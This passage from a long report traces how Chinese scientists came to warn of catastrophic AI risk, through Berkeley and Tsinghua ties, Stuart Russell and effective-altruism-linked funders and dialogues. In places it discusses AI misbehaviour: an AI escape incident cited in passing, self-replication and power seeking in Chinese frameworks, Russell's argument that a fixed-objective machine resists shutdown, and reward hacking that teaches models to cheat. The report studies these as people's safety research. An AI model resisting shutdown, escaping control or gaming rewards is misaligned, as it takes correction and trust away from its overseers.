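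Much of the evidence from 2025 favours the sceptics. If the leadership had wanted CnAISDA mainly to protect people in China, the body would probably have had staff, powers and a website in Chinese. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, says China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety is "low". Consistent with that assessment, the party newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's September 2026 call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, although Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a far more drastic demand eleven months earlier.

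The purely diplomatic explanation has problems too. In January 2026 Xi raised the danger of losing control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, and such sessions aren't meant for diplomats. The guidelines on agents also apply to Chinese developers, and foreigners have little reason to read them.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers a third explanation in the DigiChina forum. When Chinese models lagged behind, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, the leaders have more reason to care about safety and to show foreign customers that they do. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a similar explanation in May 2026, saying that the government's views had changed largely because the technology had, but also because groups in China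 had raised these issues and gained some traction. The speaker added that the leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not "made up their mind" about it.

Comparing the frameworks gives a rough way to separate the two influences. The 2024 and 2025 versions came out before any AI system had done anything like the OpenAI escape, yet they included self-replication and power seeking, and the 2025 drafters added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. The leap is a theoretical idea that no incident can have suggested. It is the same intelligence explosion that Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen's group took from Bostrom in 2021, so it must have reached the drafters through experts of some kind. The most alarming passages in the 2026 version, by contrast, rest on reported incidents.

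The scientists probably did a lot to make the idea respectable but had less influence on what the government did about it. By 2026 the government had accepted few of their more burdensome demands. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development of particular high-risk systems. In August 2026 China's foreign ministry official for AI still described broader legislation as under research. Xi had also renewed his support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects stricter testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. If that happens and the tests cover loss of control as well as political content, the case that the scientists influenced policy will be much stronger.

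### How representative are they?

Zeng's 2021 survey suggests that the scientists' basic belief is common, at least among the people his team could reach. It was slightly more common among the 63 respondents with professional honours, who come closest to being a sample of the scientists' peers.

Support falls when the question is about tradeoffs. Most of the same respondents wanted strong AI built, and many large-model researchers and developers who answered the 2023 survey opposed any pause. The Chinese signatories seem unusual more for wanting to act on the danger than for believing in it. Yao signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a position probably far from the typical Chinese researcher's view, as it would be from the typical California researcher's.

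Conference programmes give a rough idea of how much attention the subject gets. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than 100 at the 2025 World AI Conference, up from 15 the year before. That is a respectable share, but the count includes governance of every kind, and it hardly grew in a year when China set up a safety institute.

The best-known Chinese sceptics had specific reasons, some of which are now less convincing. Zhou Zhihua told Huang in 2018 that mainstream researchers weren't trying to build general AI, which is no longer true. In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons, but three years later the head of CAICT warned about it on stage in Shanghai. The Marxist objection that the danger lies in how a society uses machines, not in the machines themselves, has held up better, and the essay in the party's theory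 journal is arguably closer to it than to Yao's position.

Zheng, Yu and Zhou Hui matter here because none of them was among the original signatories. Zheng worries about AI that trains itself, and Yu worries about weapons. Zhou Hui, a lawyer, took his premise about superintelligence from the warnings of leading AI scientists. He admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

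## Academic ties with Berkeley and other Western universities

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan all spent years in the United States before they took senior posts at Tsinghua. This suggests that they brought worry about catastrophic AI risk home from Western universities, so it could reach Beijing without a local effective altruism movement. Singer and colleagues argue more cautiously that China's AI safety network is an example of foreign ideas spreading into a different political system through informal channels, without any formal international institution.

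An academic tie could have led a scientist to worry about catastrophic AI risk only if it came before their first warning and connected them to someone who was already worried. The scientists who had careers in America had them early enough, but mostly at times and places where hardly anyone was discussing the risk.

### Four careers

Yao earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972 and one in computer science at the University of Illinois in 1975. According to the Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Stanford again and Princeton, where he stayed from 1986 until he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. He spent one academic year at Berkeley, 1981–82.

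Stuart Russell, who later convened IDAIS with Yao, joined the Berkeley faculty after finishing his doctorate at Stanford in 1986, according to Thought Gallery's *Artificial Intelligence and the Human*, so he and Yao did not overlap there. They could have met at Stanford, where Yao was a professor while Russell was a student, but there is no sign that they did. In any case, few computer scientists worried about superintelligence in the 1980s. Yao's first known public references to AI safety date from around 2020, 16 years after he left the United States.

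Zhang Ya-Qin studied electrical engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China and had an American doctorate by age 23, according to the Chinese American Museum. He told George Washington University, which awarded the doctorate, that it had "completely transformed my life" and laid the foundation for his career. He worked for Microsoft from 1998 to 2014 and joined Tsinghua in 2020, according to the Committee of 100. The earliest warning from him that Sheehan found is from the first half of 2023, more than 30 years after he earned the doctorate and nine years after he left Microsoft.

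Xue's training is the most relevant of the three. According to his Tsinghua profile, he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon in 1991, and his research interests include crisis management. He taught at George Washington University before returning to Tsinghua, and in 2020 he was still an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Someone with that background might see AI as one more hazard for governments to manage, which is how Xue usually talks about it, but his background doesn't explain why he put his name to a paper about human extinction in 2023.

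Zeng Yi trained and made his career in China, and his Western ties are research partnerships he formed as an established scientist. He was a fellow of the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, from 2018 to 2020, according to the institute's *Yi Zeng*. He has also been co-director of a China-UK centre for AI ethics and governance, according to *Yi Zeng* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

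In 2020 Zeng published a paper on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu and Zhe Liu. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they thought that misunderstanding and mistrust often block cooperation more than differences of principle do, and that talk of an AI race between the United States and China makes the mistrust worse. They wanted people from different cultures to help decide which standards need to be global, and to let other standards differ between countries.

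Zeng's is the only one of the four careers with a clear early link to people who studied human extinction, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The link lasted, and the two men led the 2025 report that called for international powers to halt dangerous AI experiments. But Zeng's team wrote the Beijing Principles, which mention the risks of superintelligence, and these came out in May 2019, before the joint paper. Zeng may have been talking to the Cambridge group by then, but it is at least as likely that they sought him out because he was already working on the subject.

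| | Western tie | First known public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Posts at American universities, 1975–2004 | Around 2020 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | American doctorate, late 1980s; Microsoft, 1998–2014 | First half of 2023 |
| Xue Lan | American doctorate, 1991 | Committee norms, 2021; co-authored paper, October 2023 |
| Zeng Yi | Berggruen fellowship, 2018–20; paper with Cambridge researchers, 2020 | Beijing Principles, May 2019 |
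| Huang Tiejun | Endorsement of Russell's book, 2021 | Essay, January 2015 |

Some of these were warnings in a loose sense. Huang's essay was mostly hopeful, and the Beijing Principles only encouraged research into the risks. Any of the five may have worried privately for years. Still, the long gaps make it hard to believe that Yao, Zhang or Xue came back from America with the idea.

### Stuart Russell's route

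Russell's contacts came much later than those American careers, and he was already worried about AI risk when he made them. He founded his research group, CHAI, at Berkeley in 2016, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2019 he set out his argument for general readers in *Human Compatible*.

In the book, Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If people have left something out of the objective, a more capable machine does more damage. The machine also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. He proposes instead a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are.

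He illustrates the benefit with a calculation. Suppose a robot has a plan whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Going ahead has an expected value of +10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot asks first, the owner will stop the plan whenever its value to her is negative, so 40 per cent of cases count as 0 and the other 60 per cent average +30. Asking therefore has an expected value of +18, so the robot does best by letting its owner decide. In general, if the unknown value is U, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the expected value of the better choice between acting and switching off.

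The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about U. It can also disappear if the owner makes bad decisions, which is a serious weakness when the robot has far more information than she does.

Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, who then led BAAI, both endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's book. Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of artificial general intelligence with Russell at a major Chinese conference. Huang had been writing about superintelligence for six years by then, and his 2021 paper drew on Bostrom, not Russell, so the book probably reinforced his interest more than it created it.

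Russell also spoke to Chinese audiences in person or by video. In June 2020 he addressed the World Peace Forum in Beijing on autonomous weapons, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances*. At one of Shanghai's World AI Conferences, he told an interviewer that he hoped for less of an "arms race mentality" about being first to build superintelligent machines, according to Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*.

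Russell also spoke at Yao's institute. Tsinghua University's notice for the talk, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated 24 November 2022, six days before the release of ChatGPT, though the talk may have been earlier. His topics included machines that are uncertain about their objectives and AI that is provably safe "no matter how capable" it becomes.

On 10 June 2023 Yao and Russell held a public dialogue at BAAI's annual conference. Russell compared AI with aircraft, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He said engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody can connect what happens inside a large language model with how it behaves. He was most worried about technology companies that had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. He said humans might lose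 control of their future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

Yao was more worried about people. He said humans needed to solve their own problems before thinking about how to control AI, and asked how to stop someone from building powerful machines and sacrificing others for personal goals. He added that machines, or more accurately their owners, might try to change human behaviour, with the intention hidden inside complex programs. He wanted agreement on how to govern AI before anyone created artificial general intelligence or an arms race began.

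By his Shanghai speech thirteen months later, Yao was treating AI itself as a threat to human survival. In between, he attended two IDAIS meetings with Russell and Bengio and co-wrote a paper with them on extreme risks. The timing fits the idea that these conversations made him more worried about AI itself, but AI also improved a lot in those months. Yao had also already mentioned an arms race and general intelligence in 2023, so the change may be partly one of emphasis.

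Berkeley's CHAI was a partner in the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park, and two of the 19 signatories, Russell and the computer security researcher Dawn Song, were Berkeley professors. Russell's influence is easiest to see in the Beijing statement's interest in mathematical proofs of safety, which is very close to his own research programme. That interest would also appeal to Yao, whose field, theoretical computer science, consists largely of proofs. Zeng signed the statement too, but has since ruled out provable safety.

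Russell has also had Chinese students, including Yi Wu, who studied in Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, took his doctorate under Russell at Berkeley, and returned to teach at Yao's institute. No career connects the two professors more directly, but Wu is known mainly for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, rather than for public warnings. In early 2022 many Chinese safety researchers were working on making models reliable or interpretable, but few had taken up Russell's central problem of how to give a machine the right goals.

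### The institute in Shenzhen

"Tsinghua–Berkeley links" can mean the working relationship between Russell and Yao, the exchange of students and faculty, or a joint institute in the southern city of Shenzhen. Only the two professors' relationship has a documented connection with catastrophic AI risk.

Berkeley and Tsinghua signed a partnership agreement in 2012. Tsinghua University's *Berkeley, Tsinghua mark partnership's progress* mentions later projects including a research centre on energy and climate change and a dual-degree programme. Students on the programme could have attended a lecture by Russell, but that was not its purpose.

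The plan for the Tsinghua–Berkeley Shenzhen Institute was an addendum to the 2012 agreement, Lab Manager reported. Berkeley's chancellor, Shenzhen's mayor and Chen Jining signed it in 2014. Chen was then Tsinghua's president, and he later met Yao and Hinton as Shanghai party secretary. The institute is unlikely to have given him an early interest in AI safety, since the subject wasn't on its programme. Its first three centres covered the environment and new energy, data science, and precision medicine, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute*.

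The University of California's *Delegation of Authority* (2015), a letter from its president, Janet Napolitano, sets out the terms. Each university had a 50 per cent interest. Berkeley contributed research services, mentoring for graduate students and the use of its name. The Shenzhen government was to provide about $52 million for the first phase, and the Tsinghua Education Foundation's American arm another $22 million over five years for activities in Berkeley. Seven of the eleven board members were to come from Tsinghua or the city government. Either university could leave with 90 days' notice.

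Republican staff on two US House committees investigated the institute in *CCP on the Quad* (2024). They reported that Shenzhen had increased its commitment to at least $220 million by 2018, and that the research included smart electricity grids, tiny high-speed lasers, 3D imaging and light-based chips. They listed dozens of joint projects with Huawei, and hundreds of collaborations between the institute's researchers and China's military and defence universities. The staff were concerned that American expertise was helping the Chinese military. They had a political interest in interpreting the evidence in the worst light, and Berkeley replied that its researchers only did work that they would publish openly.

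Investigators who looked hard for sensitive AI research found work on chips and sensors, and ties to defence contractors. There was also some work on machine learning theory, including a 2019 workshop, but no sign of research on loss of control of AI.

Tsinghua folded the institute's resources into a larger unit in 2023. Tsinghua University's *Institute of Data and Information* lists seven research areas, with topics including machine learning, medical AI and "cyberspace security" but not AI safety.

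Berkeley told the House committees in 2024 that it had begun giving up its ownership of the institute. In April 2025 the Trump administration opened an investigation into Berkeley's reporting of foreign money, and the university said it was no longer affiliated with the institute, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. By October, *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, had listed Berkeley and Tsinghua first among terminated partnerships.

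The IDAIS meetings continued after the institute ended. Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin all signed the London statement in April 2026, a year after Berkeley had cut its connection, so their concern about AI risk probably didn't depend on the formal partnership. But such investigations may discourage younger American academics from working with Tsinghua on safety or anything else.

### Why so few of their peers joined them

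Foreign training is far too common among Chinese scientists to explain why a handful of them issued warnings. *CCP on the Quad* cites a Chinese claim to have recruited more than 60,000 overseas experts between 2008 and 2016. These experts were of various nationalities and included entrepreneurs and other professionals, and most presumably did not work on AI. IDAIS had only 25 signatories from Chinese institutions by 2025.

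Kai-Fu Lee's career resembles both Xue's and Zhang Ya-Qin's. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where Zhang was the first chief scientist. He was among the company heads who met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing, but nobody from his company, 01.ai, signed any of their first four statements.

Lee was running a company that trained large models, whereas Zhang had left Baidu four years before his first known warning. A person's current job may matter more than where they studied, though Zhang Peng of Z.ai, which also builds large models, signed the Beijing red lines.

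Most of the people who warned had very secure positions. Yao was in his seventies when he began to speak about AI safety, and had already won computer science's highest award. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, his former students' start-ups were worth more than $12 billion at their peak, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of the industry. Xue and Zeng sat on the national AI governance committee. These positions gave them some protection and a way to reach officials.

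They also had close ties with each other in Beijing. Zeng was chief scientist for AI ethics at Xue's institute at Tsinghua, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and directed the AI ethics centre at BAAI. The Chinese report on the Ditchley meeting from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, lists Zhang Hongjiang as a visiting professor at the institute and an adviser to BAAI. So all four Chinese signatories at Ditchley had held some kind of post at Tsinghua. Zhan Xianyuan, the assistant professor who signed the 2023 extinction statement, also works at Tsinghua AIR.

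This doesn't prove that they persuaded one another. An organiser who knows one professor at Tsinghua will naturally ask for the names of others, so the list can grow without anyone changing their mind. But a younger scientist who hears a dean or committee chairman talk about extinction learns that it is respectable to do so, which nobody could have learned from a doctorate from Washington in the 1980s.

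Contact with foreigners worried about AI risk also became much more frequent after 2023. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues note that Zeng served on its expert advisory panel and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. In March 2026 the head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Yao's college to discuss safety, according to Tsinghua University. These contacts probably influenced the scientists' current recommendations more than anything they studied as students, but came too late to explain the first warnings from Zeng, Huang and Yao.

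The scientists' years in America probably mattered most for who became known abroad. Yao and Zhang could negotiate a statement in English over three days and were familiar names to Western colleagues. Zhao Tingyang, Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu, who wrote in Chinese and mostly for Chinese readers, received much less attention from foreign campaigns. Zhao's idea travelled from China to English-language readers through Ding's newsletter.

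## What organisations linked to effective altruism supplied

Ding introduced Zhao's essay, one of the most home-grown Chinese warnings, to English readers while he was a student at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which was close to the effective altruism movement. There is no sign that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue or Zeng ever belonged to the movement, but several of the organisations that collected their signatures or arranged their meetings have documented ties to it through their founders or donors.

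### A movement that held back

Effective altruism had a tiny presence in China. At NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university, a student started an eight-week reading and discussion programme in September 2022 and ran it for two semesters. The programme was advertised as an "Arete Fellowship", without the words "effective altruism". Twelve people took part in the final semester, and one came away strongly considering a career in AI safety. The founder had trouble getting official approval, partly because the university's student organisations committee worried about foreign influence from the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Some fellows wanted to carry on, but the founder advised against it, and the group stopped.

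The movement also deliberately held back. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), Benjamin Todd of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours argued against mass outreach in Chinese. He had lived in China for almost a year and thought that first impressions would be very hard to correct, especially given the added risk of government censorship. The translation then in use, 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" (生存危机) differed by one character from the title of a computer game (生化危机).

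Todd wanted people to build a local movement from scratch, starting by personally contacting a few people with relevant expertise. Chinese writers might quote Mozi, a philosopher of about 400 BC who taught universal concern for others, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Public writing could wait until a community of around 100 people could test it.

Todd's advice seems to have had some effect. When somebody posted *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group* on the movement's forum, many readers downvoted it, and a commenter writing in Chinese guessed that Todd's article was the reason. Todd later became more favourable to expansion and praised a Chinese programme called the Tianxia Fellowship.

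The people best placed to start an effective altruism movement in China had decided to wait, so its absence is weaker evidence of Chinese resistance than it seems.

Some quieter projects went ahead. According to gpcn's *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a growing group of people working on China and "global priorities" helped support Chinese editions of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, who endorsed the Chinese *Human Compatible*, may not have known that anyone connected with effective altruism had helped with it. A China & Global Priorities Group also ran a six-week discussion course on AI and China in 2023, according to *China x AI Reference List August 2025 update* (2025).

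### Reports that the brand did not travel

The harshest account of effective altruism's reputation in China came from a Chinese writer who had worked at small companies. *AI Safety in China*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong that is unrelated to Concordia AI's newsletter of the same name, called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and blamed the idea of altruism itself. The writer guessed that only 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, and that most of them were foreigners and effective altruists.

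The writer suggested paying researchers very well and letting them tell their friends. The writer also complained that effective altruists preferred to hire people who would never work on making AI more capable, a preference that Chinese researchers found "extremely repugnant".

These are one person's impressions, and others in the discussion disagreed. One commenter blamed the language barrier and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments competently. Another asked whether the new extinction statement, which had Chinese signatories, changed that assessment. In a related discussion, a Chinese advocate of AI safety reported that a magazine interview on the subject had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The guess about jobs may also have overlooked university laboratories. By 2025 Concordia AI had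 found about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety, though some of these groups probably started after 2023.

The reports are compatible if AI safety spread more easily than effective altruism did. That November, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) described a group that would also fit this explanation. Its two founders call it one of the largest AI safety communities in China. They run courses, often for employees of AI companies, and want to place their own staff inside companies to look for faults in training tasks. Such faults let a model earn its reward without doing the task, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere.

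CMLKevin and Sun wrote in English on LessWrong, asking for donations, research partners and especially advice from experienced Western researchers. They said that talent and resources for safety were "sorely lacking" in China. They don't mention effective altruism, and no documented link justifies calling their group EA-linked.

### FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum

The best-documented case is the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the first meeting, at Ditchley Park, then founded the forum. According to his biography on FAR.AI's website, Heide had studied Chinese technology policy at two consultancies and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and then Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford. McGurk's biography describes a career at Meta and the consultancy Deloitte. Neither biography mentions effective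 altruism, so the main evidence linking the forum to the movement is its funding.

The forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project, meaning that FAR.AI, an established nonprofit, gave it a legal home and helped it build its own organisation. After the two separated, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

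Three donors have publicly disclosed grants to the forum. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists two that Open Philanthropy recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists one from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two more.

| Donor | Amount | Stated purpose |
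|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn, 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation, 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's most important funder, supplied 55 per cent of the $2.1 million in the table, and Tallinn supplied another 24 per cent. There may be other donors, and some of Open Philanthropy's money may have paid for things other than the dialogues.

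Tallinn is harder to classify, but he has close ties to the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that in 2024 he also gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, and that Todd was one of the advisers on his main round of grants. The Packard Foundation has no documented connection with effective altruism, so its arrival suggests that the dialogues had begun to appeal to more conventional philanthropists.

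FAR.AI itself had a wider range of funders by 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving (the renamed Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, a research centre at Georgetown University and a fund backed by an AI industry body. Those commitments date from 2025, after the forum had become independent, so they don't show who paid for the early dialogues.

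Two of the four IDAIS conveners, Russell and Bengio, also worked at institutes that received money from these donors. Open Philanthropy helped to fund Russell's centre at Berkeley, and Tallinn gave $4 million in 2024 to a safety programme at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Both conveners had worried about AI before those grants, so the donors were probably backing people they already agreed with. There is no sign that the institutes of the other two conveners, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, received anything from these donors.

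### How the organisers thought about their task

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is the organisers' unusually frank account of how to run such a meeting, with advice on funding, guests, confidentiality and possible harm. Heide co-wrote it while he was still at GovAI, and it came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Ditchley statement. Its publisher, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is also an Open Philanthropy grantee. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* lists $828,049 for the institute's salaries and running costs.

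Guest and colleagues had in mind dialogues whose participants would mostly be technical experts, would include people from at least American and Chinese institutions, and would not officially represent their governments. The dialogues would cover only catastrophic risk from AI systems whose goals diverge from what people want, because Guest and colleagues thought that including every possible harm would leave no time to discuss any of them properly.

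They advised organisers to choose people who would "engage constructively", such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. The guest list was therefore selective partly because of the recommended method. They also recommended keeping secret who had said what, which would explain why outsiders don't know which participant proposed or resisted a given red line.

They wrote that a public summary could show that experts in both countries were worried. Otherwise, each side might neglect safety because it assumed the other would too. On this view, a joint statement is also meant for the other country's government, and a Chinese signature is valuable mainly because Americans can see it.

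They expected Chinese guests to have closer links to their government than American guests, which might limit what they could say. They compared the Chinese guests with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. Guests from third countries would make the meeting look less like a contest between two powers. They also advised the organisers to make sure everyone understood how little influence the other guests might have, so that nobody felt betrayed if a colleague's institution ignored what the colleague had signed.

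Their list of possible harms is fairly alarming:

- Guests might go home more excited about building powerful AI than worried about it.
- They might pick up technical knowledge that speeds up development, or that spreads it to more reckless developers.
- Their careers could suffer if people at home accused them of dealing with an adversary.
- Government officials might take the meeting for an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy.

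Guest and colleagues advised finding non-partisan funding so that nobody could accuse a dialogue of favouring the United States or China. IDAIS only partly met this standard because, although none of its known donors belongs to a government or political party, none is Chinese.

Guest and colleagues also suggested proposals for participants to discuss. Their main plan combined licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters. The Ditchley signatories asked for registration and independent audits the same day, and the Venice group later wanted developers to submit safety cases before releasing advanced models. The overlap could mean that the organisers supplied the agenda, but Guest and colleagues took their plan from published papers by leading governance researchers, which the scientists could also have read. Guest and colleagues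 also insisted that participants must be able to "meaningfully shape" the result.

### Two American centres

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI is EA-linked because it received money from Open Philanthropy. Its work in China consisted mainly of Russell's lectures and friendships, his book and a part in the first IDAIS meeting. In China the centre counted as a university body regardless of its funding, and a visiting professor from Berkeley presumably raised fewer questions in Beijing than a student group with ties to Oxford would have.

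The Center for AI Safety, which the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks co-founded, organised the 2023 extinction statement. In 2024 Tallinn gave the centre $1.3 million and its lobbying arm $1 million. Those grants came after the statement, so they don't show who paid for it. The centre's documented role in China is small. It collected and checked a handful of signatures, though they included Zhang Ya-Qin's first on any text about extinction.

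One of Tallinn's grants to the centre could be awkward for everyone involved. It was $300,000 for research "of relevance to" the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls exports, including sales of advanced chips to China. The stated purpose doesn't make clear what the research concluded. In the same year, Tallinn also paid for dialogues with Chinese scientists. Someone who fears a race to superintelligence may see no contradiction in funding both, but Chinese officials might well see one, since their 2026 safety framework lists export controls among the risks.

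### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the only one of these intermediaries based in China. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). He said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Chinese AI* that he got into AI at Tsinghua and a hardware start-up, then went to Britain as an affiliate of GovAI. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models, before returning to Beijing.

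Tse, one of the founders of China's AI safety scene, came partly out of effective altruism circles, though he didn't mention the movement in that account. In *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (2018), Todd and Tse told the movement's members that few of them knew much about China and encouraged some to become specialists. The effective altruism website also has a transcript of a talk Tse gave on China and the West as an affiliate of Bostrom's institute.

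Tse also said he worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He was probably referring to the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, whose clause on superintelligence is Zeng's earliest known public warning. If so, someone who had been connected with Bostrom's institute helped with that document. Tse didn't say what he contributed, and Zeng led the work, so Tse's involvement is only a reason to be careful about calling the Principles purely Chinese.

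It is unclear who funds Concordia. It calls itself an independent social enterprise and does not appear among Tallinn's listed grants for 2024. The label "EA-linked" is therefore based on its founder's history rather than its funding.

Concordia has become well established in China. GovAI's page *Brian Tse* lists Tse as an adviser to the World AI Conference, an expert on the safety committee of the national AI industry alliance, and an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia takes part in national committees that set AI standards, advises government bodies and helps companies with safety, including by testing their models. Speakers at its July 2026 forum in Shanghai included Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

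Concordia's staff have mixed backgrounds. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng, who has managed Concordia's work with the United Nations and on unofficial dialogues, previously worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* lists Yawen Duan, a mentor on its training programme for AI safety researchers, under both Concordia and the Safe AI Forum.

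### What stood in for a movement

In the West, effective altruism supplied ideas, recruits, money, meetings and jobs. Chinese scientists got these from several places, and some were in short supply.

The ideas came mostly from books, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Later, people from the movement helped bring Russell's book to Chinese readers. Zhao Tingyang and Liu Yidong developed their own arguments, but these had less effect on the statements scientists signed.

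Recruitment hardly existed. The senior scientists didn't need recruiting, and younger people had little to join apart from a few courses and small groups. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* roughly estimates that only about 100 people worldwide were working full-time in 2021 to improve coordination between China and the West on AI safety. 80,000 Hours had been encouraging people to do this work since 2018.

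The Chinese state and universities paid the scientists' salaries and ran their institutes, while foreign donors paid for much of the international discussion. Neither funded much technical safety research, which is why Fu Jie complained in 2024 and the founders of the new community asked for donations in 2026.

The EA-linked organisations mattered most through meetings, but China had other ways of talking to foreigners about AI. By 2026, Brookings Institution scholars had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*. The Berggruen Institute, which helped to host the Venice meeting, had made Zeng a fellow years earlier.

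Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, but only two focused on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Another organisation might eventually have filled this gap, but this one did so in October 2023.

The jobs were overwhelmingly at Chinese organisations. Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and government research institutes employ most of the people in this report, and Concordia employs a few more. 80,000 Hours suggests jobs at DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, but warns that people who take them might simply speed up AI development. A foreign movement could not have supplied research posts close to government however much it spent, and 80,000 Hours notes that these posts usually favour Chinese citizens.

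### Three accounts of the warnings

One explanation for the warnings is that concern spread between professors through academic ties. The best evidence for this is Russell's conversations with Yao and Zeng's work with Cambridge, while American doctorates from decades earlier are weak evidence. The tie to Russell is the most important, but Open Philanthropy helped to fund his centre, so his influence could be credited to universities or to effective altruism's donors.

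The EA-linked intermediaries explain much of what happened after 2022. They gave the scientists regular meetings, foreign co-signatories and a place to turn general worry into red lines. They can't explain Huang's essay of January 2015 or Gao's part in the 2021 paper, and Zhang Hongjiang and Yao were speaking about the dangers before the first IDAIS meeting. Tse's work in Beijing is the main reason to think the intermediaries may have had some influence in the earlier years.

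The third account is that Chinese experts worked through the problem independently, with the state's backing. Singer and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) trace China's safety network to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and say that distinctively domestic priorities shaped it as it grew. However, it is not clear that the state backed the warnings when they began, and several of the early authors were reading Bostrom, which qualifies the claim of independence.

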